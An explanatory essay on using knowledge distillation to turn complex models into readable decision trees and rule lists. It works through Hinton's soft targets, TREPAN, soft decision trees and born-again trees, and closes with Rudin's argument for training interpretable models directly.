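# Simple distilled models as explanations of AI for technical and non-technical audiences

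## Distillation, explanation and the people who need it

Knowledge distillation is a machine-learning technique in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger, more complex one (the teacher) by training on its answers. Engineers mostly use it to produce models that need less computing power. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people, use it to try to explain the teacher. If the student is simple enough to read and behaves enough like the teacher, people may be able to understand the teacher by reading the student. The most ambitious hope is that one small model could serve both the engineer who has to check a system and the patient or loan applicant affected by its decisions.

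### Models that people can and cannot read

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer of units. Anyone who has the file can look up every weight, but the weights are hard to interpret because there are so many of them and a single one rarely stands for anything a person would recognise as a reason. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a speech-recognition network, already slightly outdated at the time, with eight hidden layers of 2,560 units and about 85 million parameters. A list of those parameters would describe the network completely but would not explain its outputs.

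Some other kinds of model are easier to follow. Imagine a bank that decides on loans. A decision tree asks a question, and the answer determines which question comes next:

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
   yes: Savings above 5,000?   yes: approve   no: refuse
   no:  Income above 20,000?   yes: approve   no: refuse
```

A rule list runs from top to bottom, and the first rule that fits the applicant settles the matter:

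```
If the applicant has missed more than two payments, refuse.
Otherwise, if income is above 20,000, approve.
Otherwise, refuse.
```

A linear model adds up points:

```
Add 1 point for every 10,000 of income.
Subtract 2 points for every missed payment.
Approve if the total is 2 or more.
```

Researchers call models like these interpretable because their own structure is meant to serve as their explanation. But that structure doesn't guarantee that people can understand them. In *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) worked with data such as the Facebook pages a person has liked, where a linear model can have thousands or even millions of weights. They count such a model as a black box, meaning a model whose workings a person cannot follow, and they doubt that anyone can make sense of a tree with thousands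 of leaves (its end points).

### How the student learns

Distillation starts with a trained teacher model. An engineer collects inputs, which may be the teacher's own training data or new cases for which nobody knows the true answer. The engineer runs the teacher on each input and records its output as the label. The engineer then trains the student on these pairs in the usual way, treating the labels as the true answers.

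*Explaining Any ML Model?* (2022) points out that training pushes the student towards the complex model's outputs rather than the true ones. If the bank's network wrongly refuses self-employed applicants, a good student will refuse them too. This makes the student useful to someone who wants to know what the network does. It is also why the teacher's labels are worth using even when true labels are available. According to Ramon and colleagues, replacing the true labels with the teacher's can substantially improve the match between the two models.

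A label like "refuse" is a hard target, a bare answer. The teacher usually has more to offer. A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, and $T$ is a number called the temperature, normally set to 1. Hinton and colleagues call these probabilities soft targets when a student trains on them. In their illustration, a network has only a small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times likelier than mistaking it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a BMW the scores 5, 2 and 0:

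| Class | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

From the right-hand column, the student learns that the object is a car and that this car is much more like a truck than like a carrot. The column for temperature 1 contains the same information, but there it has little effect on training. Suppose a student swaps the scores of the truck and the carrot. At temperature 1, this mistake raises its training penalty (the cross-entropy, which measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's) by about 0.08. At temperature 4, the increase is about 0.85, roughly ten times as much. The figure for temperature 4 includes multiplying the penalty by $T^2$, which Hinton and colleagues recommend when training also uses true labels, because high temperatures otherwise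 weaken the training signal from the soft targets. After training, the student goes back to temperature 1.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the normal way and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at temperature 20. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network that made 146 errors had none of the usual safeguards against overfitting. More surprisingly, a small network distilled without any images of 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3". That figure is a little generous, because they tuned the correction on the test images. The small network had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's soft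 targets for 2s and 8s that resemble one.

*Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) observes that soft targets lose their benefit when the teacher is very accurate and confident, because they then resemble hard targets. Raising the temperature counteracts this, but a very small student may then use its limited capacity on classes to which the teacher gave very low probability. In the MNIST experiments, students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with only 30, which are still much larger than a tree that fits on a page, did best between 2.5 and 4.

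### Compression and explanation

Distillation was used for explanation before it was used for compression. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the explanatory use to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant devised a routine for reading if-then rules off a simple network. This grew into the field of rule extraction during the 1990s. Setiono and Liu, in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (1995), argued that networks were considered black boxes only because there was no proper technique for explaining them. Some methods of the time analysed the network unit by unit. Others, including the tree-building algorithm TREPAN, learned rules from the network's inputs and outputs, and were already a form of distillation. Compression developed separately, as a way to save computation. In 2006 Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained a single small model on data labelled by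 a large collection of models, and in 2015 Hinton and colleagues added a temperature parameter and named the procedure distillation. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis that applies the term more broadly, notes that Hinton and colleagues meant only compression by it.

The difference between compression and explanation is clearest in the speech experiment. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies of their 85-million-parameter network, averaged the predictions, and distilled the group into one network. This student classified 60.8% of the sound frames correctly, against 61.1% for the group of ten and 58.9% for a network of the same size trained without a teacher. The distillation succeeded as compression, but it doesn't help explain the model, because the student is as hard to interpret as any of its teachers.

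*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats distillation for explanation as a separate use, in which the student must be a "white-box" model that people can inspect directly. A recent survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), nevertheless groups TREPAN, Hinton's method and the later soft decision trees together because they share a training procedure. They differ only in the choice of student, which almost entirely determines how useful the result is as an explanation.

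### Surrogates and replacements

Once the bank has its simple student, it can keep using the network to make decisions and offer the student as an account of what the network does, in which case the student is a surrogate. If the bank instead switches the network off and uses the student to make decisions, the student is a replacement.

The two jobs call for different tests. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share in which the student gives the teacher's answer, right or wrong. Zhou showed that the two can conflict. If the bank's network is right about 90 applicants out of 100, a student that copies it every time has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A second student that gives the right answer in four of the ten cases where the network is wrong, and copies it in all the others, has 96% fidelity and 94% accuracy. The second student is the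 better replacement for the network but the worse surrogate, because anyone using it to find the network's mistakes would miss four of them.

Zhou complained that researchers had been grading extracted rules on both fidelity and accuracy without saying whether the rules were meant as replacements or surrogates. He proposed dropping fidelity when assessing replacements and accuracy when assessing surrogates. The advice is sound, and it makes many published claims easier to interpret, because a report that a student "performs well" means little unless readers know what the student is for.

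A student with high fidelity can still give the wrong reasons for its teacher's decisions. Suppose the network refuses people because of their postcode, and poor postcodes and low incomes nearly always go together in the bank's records. A tree that splits on income could then match the network in almost every case, but an applicant who asked for the reason would be told "income", which would be false. The tree's explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the teacher reaches its answers. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling agreement in predictions "external fidelity", which does not guarantee "internal fidelity", or agreement in how the models decide. One way to estimate internal fidelity, described in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate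 Rule Sets* (2022), is to compute how much each input contributed to the output in both models and compare the results. Ras and colleagues suggest treating a student's explanation as a hypothesis about the teacher, which seems about right.

### The price of simplicity

A student can nearly always match its teacher better by growing. Most methods in this area therefore minimise some version of the following sum, given here in the notation of *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*:

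$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

The teacher is $h$ and the student is $g$, which is chosen from a permitted family $\mathcal{G}$, such as all decision trees. $L(g,h)$ measures how much the two disagree. The simplest choice is the share of cases in which their answers differ, which is one minus the fidelity. $R(g)$ measures the student's complexity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists the depth of a tree and the number of rules among the possible measures. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra disagreement we accept in return for a simpler student.

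With invented figures, take three trees that disagree with the teacher in 15%, 7% and 3% of cases, and let complexity be the number of leaves. The lowest total in each column wins:

| Tree | Disagreement | Total at λ = 0.001 | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leaves | 0.15 | 0.153 | 0.18 | **0.30** |
| 8 leaves | 0.07 | 0.078 | **0.15** | 0.47 |
| 40 leaves | 0.03 | **0.07** | 0.43 | 2.03 |

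Each tree is the best one for some value of $\lambda$. The mathematics doesn't determine which value to use, so *Explaining Any ML Model?* concludes that the best surrogate depends on how its users balance fidelity against complexity. Some methods instead limit the size of the tree, excluding any tree beyond a certain depth however well it matches the model.

The trade-off between simplicity and fidelity is easier to manage when the student covers only part of what the teacher does. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates this with a straight line, which cannot follow the whole of a winding boundary between "approve" and "refuse" but can closely follow a short stretch of it. The student stays simple and its fidelity is high, but it holds only for applicants in that region.

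If the simple model is meant to replace the teacher, the first term of the sum should use the true answers instead of the teacher's. It is then unclear what purpose the teacher still serves.

### Two audiences

The people who might read a student fall roughly into two groups. A technical audience builds, tests or audits models. A non-technical audience uses a model's output or is affected by it, and has no training in machine learning. Despite their medical expertise, doctors belong in the second group along with their patients. Researchers have had both groups in mind from early on. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, which introduced TREPAN, said that both "designers and end-users" must understand how a system reaches its decisions to have confidence in it.

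The two groups want different things. An auditor wants the whole model, to check whether it has picked up a false trend or a social bias. An applicant who has been refused credit wants to know about one decision, and in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act obliges the lender to give reasons for it. A small tree is appealing partly because it seems to offer both, the full diagram for the auditor and a single path through it for the applicant. But an auditor might be willing to work through forty leaves where an applicant would give up after three, so they would choose different values of $\lambda$. Ras and colleagues want medical systems to give reasons that both physicians and patients can follow, but they also say that using distilled models takes specialised knowledge of both the field of application and the kind of model the student is.

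There are three views on how to give these readers a simple model. One is to train a complex model first and distill it into a simple one, because a simple model can learn more from a strong teacher than from the data alone. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for training an interpretable model from the start wherever possible, because an approximate surrogate introduces its own errors and opacity. The third view is that neither method makes a model simple, because simplicity depends on what a given reader can do with the model.

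## The case for distilling a complex model into a simple one

One reason to distill a complex model into a simple one is that training a readable model directly may give worse predictions. On some problems, neural networks find patterns that tree and rule learners miss. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) argued that people who need to understand a model might still use a network because its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of any learning algorithm to prefer some patterns over others, suits certain problems better. He cited several studies in which networks predicted better than tree and rule learners. He also pointed to tasks that few of those learners could handle, such as predicting the next step in a sequence, where the model has to carry information from one step to the next.

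But a pattern that takes a complex model to find may still be simple to state. The bank's network may need thousands of weights to learn from past loans which applicants repay, yet the pattern it finds may fit into a short tree. Supporters of distillation therefore want to use the complex model for learning and give people the simple one to read. A tree learner with a few hundred past loans often goes wrong because it runs out of examples. An engineer who has a trained network can make up as many applicants as she likes, have the network label them, and train the tree on the results. The argument assumes that a small tree can express most of what the network has learned, and where it can't, the copy loses the network's advantage.

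In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) gave two reasons for not trying to explain a network by reading the network itself. First, the effect of one unit in a hidden layer depends on what all the other units in the layer are doing, so it is very hard to say what any single unit is for. Second, deep networks get their accuracy from a very large number of weak regularities in the data, and nothing in the network separates the real regularities from those that appear in the training set by chance. They concluded that it was wise to stop trying to explain decisions through individual units and instead train a tree that gives the same answers in a completely different way.

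### TREPAN

Craven wanted a method that would work on any network architecture, handle large networks, and produce descriptions that matched the network closely and that experts in the field could understand. Many earlier methods worked only on networks with a special design or training procedure. Others avoided that restriction but, according to Craven and Shavlik, typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. Their algorithm, TREPAN, published in 1995, needs only a trained network it can query and the network's training data.

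TREPAN grows a tree in much the same way as C4.5, a standard tree learner of the time. It starts with a single node holding all the examples, picks the question that best separates the classes, and repeats this in each branch. As in any distillation, the labels come from the teacher, which Craven and Shavlik call the oracle.

The oracle also solves the shortage of data. One test problem had records of 303 heart patients, with about 270 available for training in each round. After three levels of questions, a balanced tree has eight nodes with about 34 patients each, and a learner that has to choose among 13 features with so few patients will often choose badly. TREPAN therefore generates more cases. It collects the conditions on the path to the node, such as "missed a payment" and "income below 20,000", draws a random value for each feature that meets those conditions, and has the network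 label the results. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing any split. The random values follow the distribution of each feature in the training data, so generated incomes look like real incomes. But TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can also generate a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the tree may use some of its few questions to match the network's answers on impossible cases like this.

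An ordinary tree asks about one feature at each node. TREPAN can also ask whether at least m out of n conditions hold. Suppose the bank's network refuses anyone who meets two of three conditions. TREPAN can express this in one node:

```
At least 2 of these 3?
   missed a payment in the past year
   income below 20,000
   savings below 5,000
yes: refuse     no: approve
```

A tree with one feature per node needs five nodes for the same rule, because it has to repeat the questions about income and savings in both branches. For a rule that requires any three of six conditions, it would need 34. Trying every set of conditions would take too long, so TREPAN starts with the best single condition, say the missed payment, and keeps adding conditions as long as the question separates the classes better. Each addition either leaves the required number unchanged or raises it by one. Here it could go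 from "1 of 1" to "2 of 2" by adding low income, and then to "2 of 3" by adding low savings.

Most tree learners finish one branch before they start on the next. TREPAN always expands the node where the tree could gain the most fidelity, which it estimates with this formula:

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Here reach is the share of all cases that arrive at node $n$, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree currently matches the network. The product is the share of all cases that arrive at the node and get a different answer from the network's. A node that receives 60% of applicants and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.03. A node that receives 10% of applicants and matches the network on 60% of them scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits the second node first.

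This order matters because Craven and Shavlik stopped the tree early to keep it readable. They allowed 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a question), the number in a complete tree four questions deep. Best-first growth places those 15 questions where they are expected to remove the most disagreement. A branch can also end sooner if the network gives nearly everyone in it the same answer. To check this, TREPAN generates cases until there is more than a 95% chance that at least 95% of the cases in the branch get the same answer.

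Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and identifying the party of US Congress members from their votes. They compared its trees with those C4.5 learned from the true labels. The symbol counts below include every condition in every question, so a "2 of 3" node counts as three.

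| | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy of TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Internal nodes, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Internal nodes, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
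| Symbols, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Symbols, TREPAN | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter problem. The most striking result was on protein coding, where TREPAN's tree had 10 nodes to C4.5's 155 and was slightly more accurate. Node counts make TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because each node can hold several conditions. Measured in symbols, TREPAN's tree was about a quarter of the size of C4.5's on protein coding and slightly or considerably larger on the other three problems.

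The comparison also leaves open how much the network contributed to TREPAN's results. Craven and Shavlik limited TREPAN to 15 nodes but let C4.5 grow to whatever size predicted best, so the comparison doesn't show how a 15-node C4.5 tree would have done. They also tested ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n questions but learns from the true labels. It was less accurate than TREPAN on every problem, by seven points on heart disease and by half a point on protein coding, where its tree had 66 nodes and 455 symbols. So m-of-n questions alone don't account for TREPAN's results. On protein coding, TREPAN's main advantage over ID2-of-3 was a much smaller tree with about the same accuracy.

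The networks in these tests were tiny by today's standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. Their size is less of a concern because TREPAN doesn't use a network's internal structure. In his thesis, Craven also applied it to a network that predicted exchange rates and another that controlled lifts.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) replaces the tree-growing algorithm with a language model that can only query each clinical model and must build a surrogate from the answers. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to a calculation tool. Across the 32 clinical models, the surrogates' predictions differed from the originals' by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. If the original puts a patient's risk at 20%, an error of 0.126 could move it to about 22%. The language model did worst on neural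 networks, with an average difference of 0.269, although the researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to describe.

### Soft decision trees

TREPAN learns only from the network's final answers, not the probabilities behind them. Frosst and Hinton wanted a tree that could learn from those probabilities, called soft targets, as a network does, by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error. Ordinary trees don't allow this because their questions have yes-or-no answers, and a small change to a threshold usually changes none of them. In a soft decision tree, every case goes down both branches at every node, with a probability for each.

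Each inner node $i$ has a filter $\mathbf{w}_i$, which is a list of weights, one for every input. For images the filter has one weight per pixel, so people can look at it as a picture. Like a unit in a network, the node adds up its weighted inputs, together with a constant $b_i$. It then converts the total into the probability of going right:

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big)$$

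The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ pushes that value towards 0 or 1 so that the decisions don't become too soft. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. If an image goes right at the first node with probability 0.9 and then left at the second with probability 0.8, it takes both branches with probability 0.72.

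Each leaf $\ell$ has its own probability distribution over the classes, $Q^\ell$. The leaf learns this distribution during training and afterwards gives it to every image that arrives, whatever the image looks like, which is why Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots". Training adjusts all the filters and leaves together to reduce a loss:

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k$$

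$P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$, and $T$ is the target, which in Frosst and Hinton's MNIST experiment combined the true label with the network's probabilities. In words, they describe the loss as the cross-entropy between each leaf's distribution and the target, weighted by the probability of reaching the leaf. Their printed equation also takes the logarithm of the double sum, which must be a slip, because that sum is never positive.

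In their tree for MNIST handwritten digits, one node near the bottom only separates 3s from 8s. Its filter responds to ink in the two gaps that would have to be closed to turn a 3 into an 8. To see how training adjusts such a filter, suppose one leaf below it gives 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "8", the other leaf gives the reverse, and the target for an image is 0.85 for "3" and 0.15 for "8". The cross-entropy is 0.43 at the first leaf and 1.97 at the second. If the filter sends the image to the first leaf with probability 0.8, the loss is 0.8 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 1.97, or 0.74. With probability 0.95, it would be 0.51. Training therefore changes the filter so that similar images go to the first leaf more often.

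Without further help, training tended to get stuck. A node would begin to send almost every image the same way, and at that point $\sigma$ is so flat that small changes to the filter barely affect the loss. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for unbalanced nodes:

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big[0.5 \log \alpha_i + 0.5 \log (1-\alpha_i)\big]$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the average share of cases that node $i$ sends to the right, with each case weighted by its probability of reaching the node. Ignoring $\lambda$, a node that splits its cases evenly adds 0.69 to the penalty, and one that sends 99% of them the same way adds 2.31. Even splits make less sense further down the tree, where a node may deal with only two classes of unequal size, so halving the penalty at each level improved accuracy.

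A trained soft tree can make a prediction either by averaging the distributions of all its leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each, or by using only the most probable leaf. Averaging was marginally more accurate, but Frosst and Hinton chose the single leaf because the explanation then consists only of the filters on the path to it. In a tree of depth 8, that is 8 filters instead of 255.

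On MNIST, a soft tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% accuracy when it learned only from the true labels. Learning from a network with 99.21% accuracy as well raised this to 96.76%, closing about half of the gap. On Connect4, a set of positions from the board game labelled with the final result, distillation raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. An earlier kind of tree trained by gradient descent reached 76.50% at the same depth and 77.45% at depth 20. On Letter, which describes capital letters by simple numerical measurements, distillation raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, still far below the 95.9% of the group of networks the tree learned from.

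The Connect4 tree also gave Frosst and Hinton an example of what people might learn from a readable model. The filter at its first node separates games with pieces on the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. They inferred that games fall into two distinct types, which develop so differently that separating them improves the tree's performance. Craven had listed such discoveries among the reasons for wanting comprehensible models. However, this one rests on their reading of a picture, and they don't report checking it in any other way.

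Frosst and Hinton replace the network with their tree, so the tree's paths explain its own decisions, even though the network worked differently. However, the tree is less accurate than the network. Craven and Shavlik offered their trees mainly as surrogates, which explain a network that stays in use. This loses no accuracy, but the tree may describe the network wrongly.

Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, distilled networks into ordinary decision trees, which test one input feature at a time. Each tree predicts the network's scores for all classes at once, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Each leaf stores the average scores of the training cases that reach it, and the tree predicts the class with the highest average. For trees limited to ten levels, distillation raised accuracy from 84.50%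 to 86.55% on MNIST and from 70.44% to 73.42% on Connect4. The original networks reached 99.25% and 86.62%. Liu and colleagues report a gain of about 1% to 5%, but the gain over the better of their two undistilled trees at each depth was between 0.8 and 3.2 percentage points.

The choice of student mattered more than the teacher did. At depth 8 on MNIST, the ordinary tree was 81.25% accurate after distillation and the soft tree 96.76%, because each node in the soft tree weighs every pixel in the image instead of testing just one. The ordinary tree's tests are shorter, but readers can't learn much about a digit from "is pixel 412 darker than 80?" either. Trees that test one input at a time are better suited to data such as loan records, where people already understand what each input means.

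### Optimal trees and exact copies

TREPAN and the tree learner that Liu and colleagues used are greedy. They choose the best question for the current node and never go back, although a question that looks slightly worse now may lead to a better tree overall. Researchers accepted this because finding the best tree is NP-complete, meaning that the time every known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) lists exact algorithms that faster computers have since made practical, and concludes that these algorithms make decision trees more useful as surrogates.

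Many of these algorithms exploit the fact that the best tree below a question consists of the best tree for each of its two branches. They solve each smaller problem once, store the result, and abandon any partial tree as soon as they can prove that it won't beat the best one so far. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that in several studies where the labels were the true answers, optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. The survey adds that engineers could run the same programs on a teacher's outputs. This would produce the tree or rule list with the best possible balance of fidelity and simplicity on those cases. It could also satisfy extra conditions, for example that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

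Exact algorithms make a disappointing result informative. If TREPAN's 15-node tree matches the network on 86% of cases, a better 15-node tree may exist, whereas if an exact algorithm returns 86%, no 15-node tree does better on that data. The bank then has to accept a larger tree or try another kind of student. CORELS, which finds optimal rule lists, can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but only a modest number of features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. SPLIT, a 2025 algorithm, compromises by optimising the top of the tree and growing the rest greedily.

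Even an optimal tree can give different answers from its teacher. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) solves this problem for random forests, which are groups of decision trees that vote. Its method computes the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input. This helps because a person might follow one tree but can hardly keep track of ten at once. Breiman and Shang had trained a single "born-again" tree in 1996 on data that such a group had labelled, but it only approximated the group. The 2020 method isn't strictly distillation, because it works from the forest's structure instead of training on its outputs, but the resulting tree serves the same purpose as a distilled student.

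Suppose the trees in a bank's forest only ever compare income with 10,000 and 20,000, and savings with 5,000 and 15,000. These thresholds divide all possible applicants into nine boxes. The forest must treat everyone in a box alike, because none of its trees can tell them apart, so its answers for the nine boxes describe its behaviour completely. The task is then to find the shallowest tree that reproduces them. If a block of boxes $R$ all have the same answer, it needs no questions and its depth $\Phi(R)$ is zero. Otherwise the algorithm considers every way of cutting the block in two:

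$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{cuts}} \big\{ 1 + \max(\Phi(R_1), \Phi(R_2)) \big\}$$

The 1 counts the question that splits the block, and the maximum is the depth of the deeper of the two trees that follow. The algorithm solves each block once and reuses the result. This is easy with nine boxes, but nine thresholds on each of eight features would create 100 million. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, and so is even checking that a given tree matches a forest on every input.

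They tested the method on forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep:

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy of forest and exact tree | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 31.2 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Credit (FICO) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
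| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 21.5 | 79.0% | 79.0% |

The exact trees in the table are the shallowest possible. For breast cancer, even the exact tree with the fewest leaves has 890, and finding it took 23 minutes. Vidal and colleagues also have a faster method that guarantees an exact copy but not the smallest one. Its trees were about a fifth larger on average, and it handled data with 50 features and over 130,000 cases in less than a minute.

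Much of an exact tree deals with cases that never occur. For instance, the forest makes a prediction for pregnant men, and the tree has to reproduce it. Vidal and colleagues therefore prune every split that has no training cases on one side. This makes the trees far smaller with almost no effect on accuracy, and the 16-leaf credit tree is about as close as this research comes to the student that supporters of distillation have in mind. However, a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input.

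The guarantee is valuable because it rules out false explanations in which the tree uses income but the teacher uses postcode. The two models would give different answers for an applicant with a low income and a wealthy postcode, so they couldn't be equal on every input. If no such applicant appears in the training data, pruning the tree can reintroduce the problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a compromise that requires equality only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data. How much protection this gives depends on how broadly one defines those regions.

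Neural networks are harder to copy exactly. In many of them, each hidden unit either passes on its total or outputs zero, and once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a single linear formula. A tree can therefore copy the network by testing one unit after another and storing the right formula at each leaf. But 100 units can have up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns. RENTT, the algorithm in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), builds only the branches for patterns that occur in the data, and can add others when new inputs need them. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) also starts from a given set of inputs, follows each one through the network, and merges the resulting decision paths into a tree. When a tree's tests stand for units of the network, each test involves a weighted sum of many inputs,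 so even an exact tree is little easier to follow than the network.

Another way to keep the student small is to have it answer only the cases it handles well. The method in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) grows an ordinary tree, then passes the low-accuracy leaves to the black box. The bank could then give many applicants a decision with a readable reason and leave the rest to the network. Ignoring the later handover while growing the tree does little harm if the black box is about equally accurate everywhere. If its accuracy varies a lot between groups of applicants, the mathematical guarantee can become too weak to mean anything.

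### What a simple student offers its readers

Supporters argue for distillation on grounds of communication as well as accuracy. Like Craven and Shavlik, Liu and colleagues want both end-users and designers to understand a model's predictions. They add that designers need this understanding to improve the model's features and settings.

Technical and non-technical readers can both trace the path through a decision tree to its answer. An applicant can use it to see why they were refused, and an engineer can use it to find where a wrong answer came from. Frosst and Hinton argue that a tree's decisions are easy to explain because each depends on a short sequence of questions asked directly about the input, without hidden layers.

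A small tree fits on a page, so an auditor can look for bad rules before they affect anyone. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) distils a large language model's choices into a tree while the model supervises a running system and decides how to recover from problems. Rules start short and grow longer only when the language model contradicts them. A rule takes over once the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and all other cases still go to the language model. The rules take their thresholds from the system's own tests, so they look like rules an engineer might have written, and people can print and audit the whole tree. Experts outside machine learning could also check a tree against their own knowledge, as a cardiologist could with a tree for heart disease.

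Finally, people can contest a rule. An applicant refused for an income below 20,000 can produce a payslip or argue that the threshold is unfair, but she can't do much with a list of weights. If the tree is only a surrogate, however, correcting it doesn't change the network's decisions. *Editable XAI* (2026) addresses this with a system that distils a network into approximate rules and can also convert a user's tree into an exactly equivalent network. Each question in the tree becomes a pair of units, one for "true" and one for "false", and further units combine the answers along each path. Someone who disagrees with a rule can therefore rewrite it and get a network that follows the new version.

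The two papers that did most to establish this approach didn't test any of these benefits on people. Craven and Shavlik wrote that comprehensibility is "problematic to measure", so they counted nodes and symbols, and argued from the counts that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones. Their argument assumes a patient would find one "at least 2 of these 3" question no harder than three simple ones. Frosst and Hinton printed pictures of their filters and described what they saw in them.

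## The case for training a simple model from the start

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment usually don't need a complex model, although supporters of distillation assume that one is needed. She accepts complex models as research tools, for example to find out what accuracy is possible on a problem. But she wants the model that makes the decisions to be interpretable and trained on the true answers.

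### Why Rudin rejects surrogates

Suppose the bank keeps its network and explains it with a tree. If the tree matched the network on every applicant, the bank could use the tree alone. If the tree sometimes differs from the network, some of its explanations are wrong. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate with 90% fidelity, which misdescribes one decision in ten. She argues that readers who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, and so can't trust the network.

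This part of the argument is weaker for a single decision, because the bank can run both models on every application and withhold the tree's explanation whenever they disagree. But comparing their answers can't reveal when the models reach the same answer for different reasons, such as when the tree uses income and the network uses postcode. Rudin considers this the more important problem, and would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

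She also writes that an explanation cannot have perfect fidelity. Vidal and colleagues showed that it can by computing decision trees that exactly reproduce random forests, but this supports her conclusion, because a bank with an exact and readable copy of its forest has no reason to keep the forest.

A surrogate also gives engineers a second model to check. If the tree refuses applicants with high savings, the fault may be in the network or in the tree, and the engineers have to find out which. If they train an interpretable model from the start, they only have to check that model.

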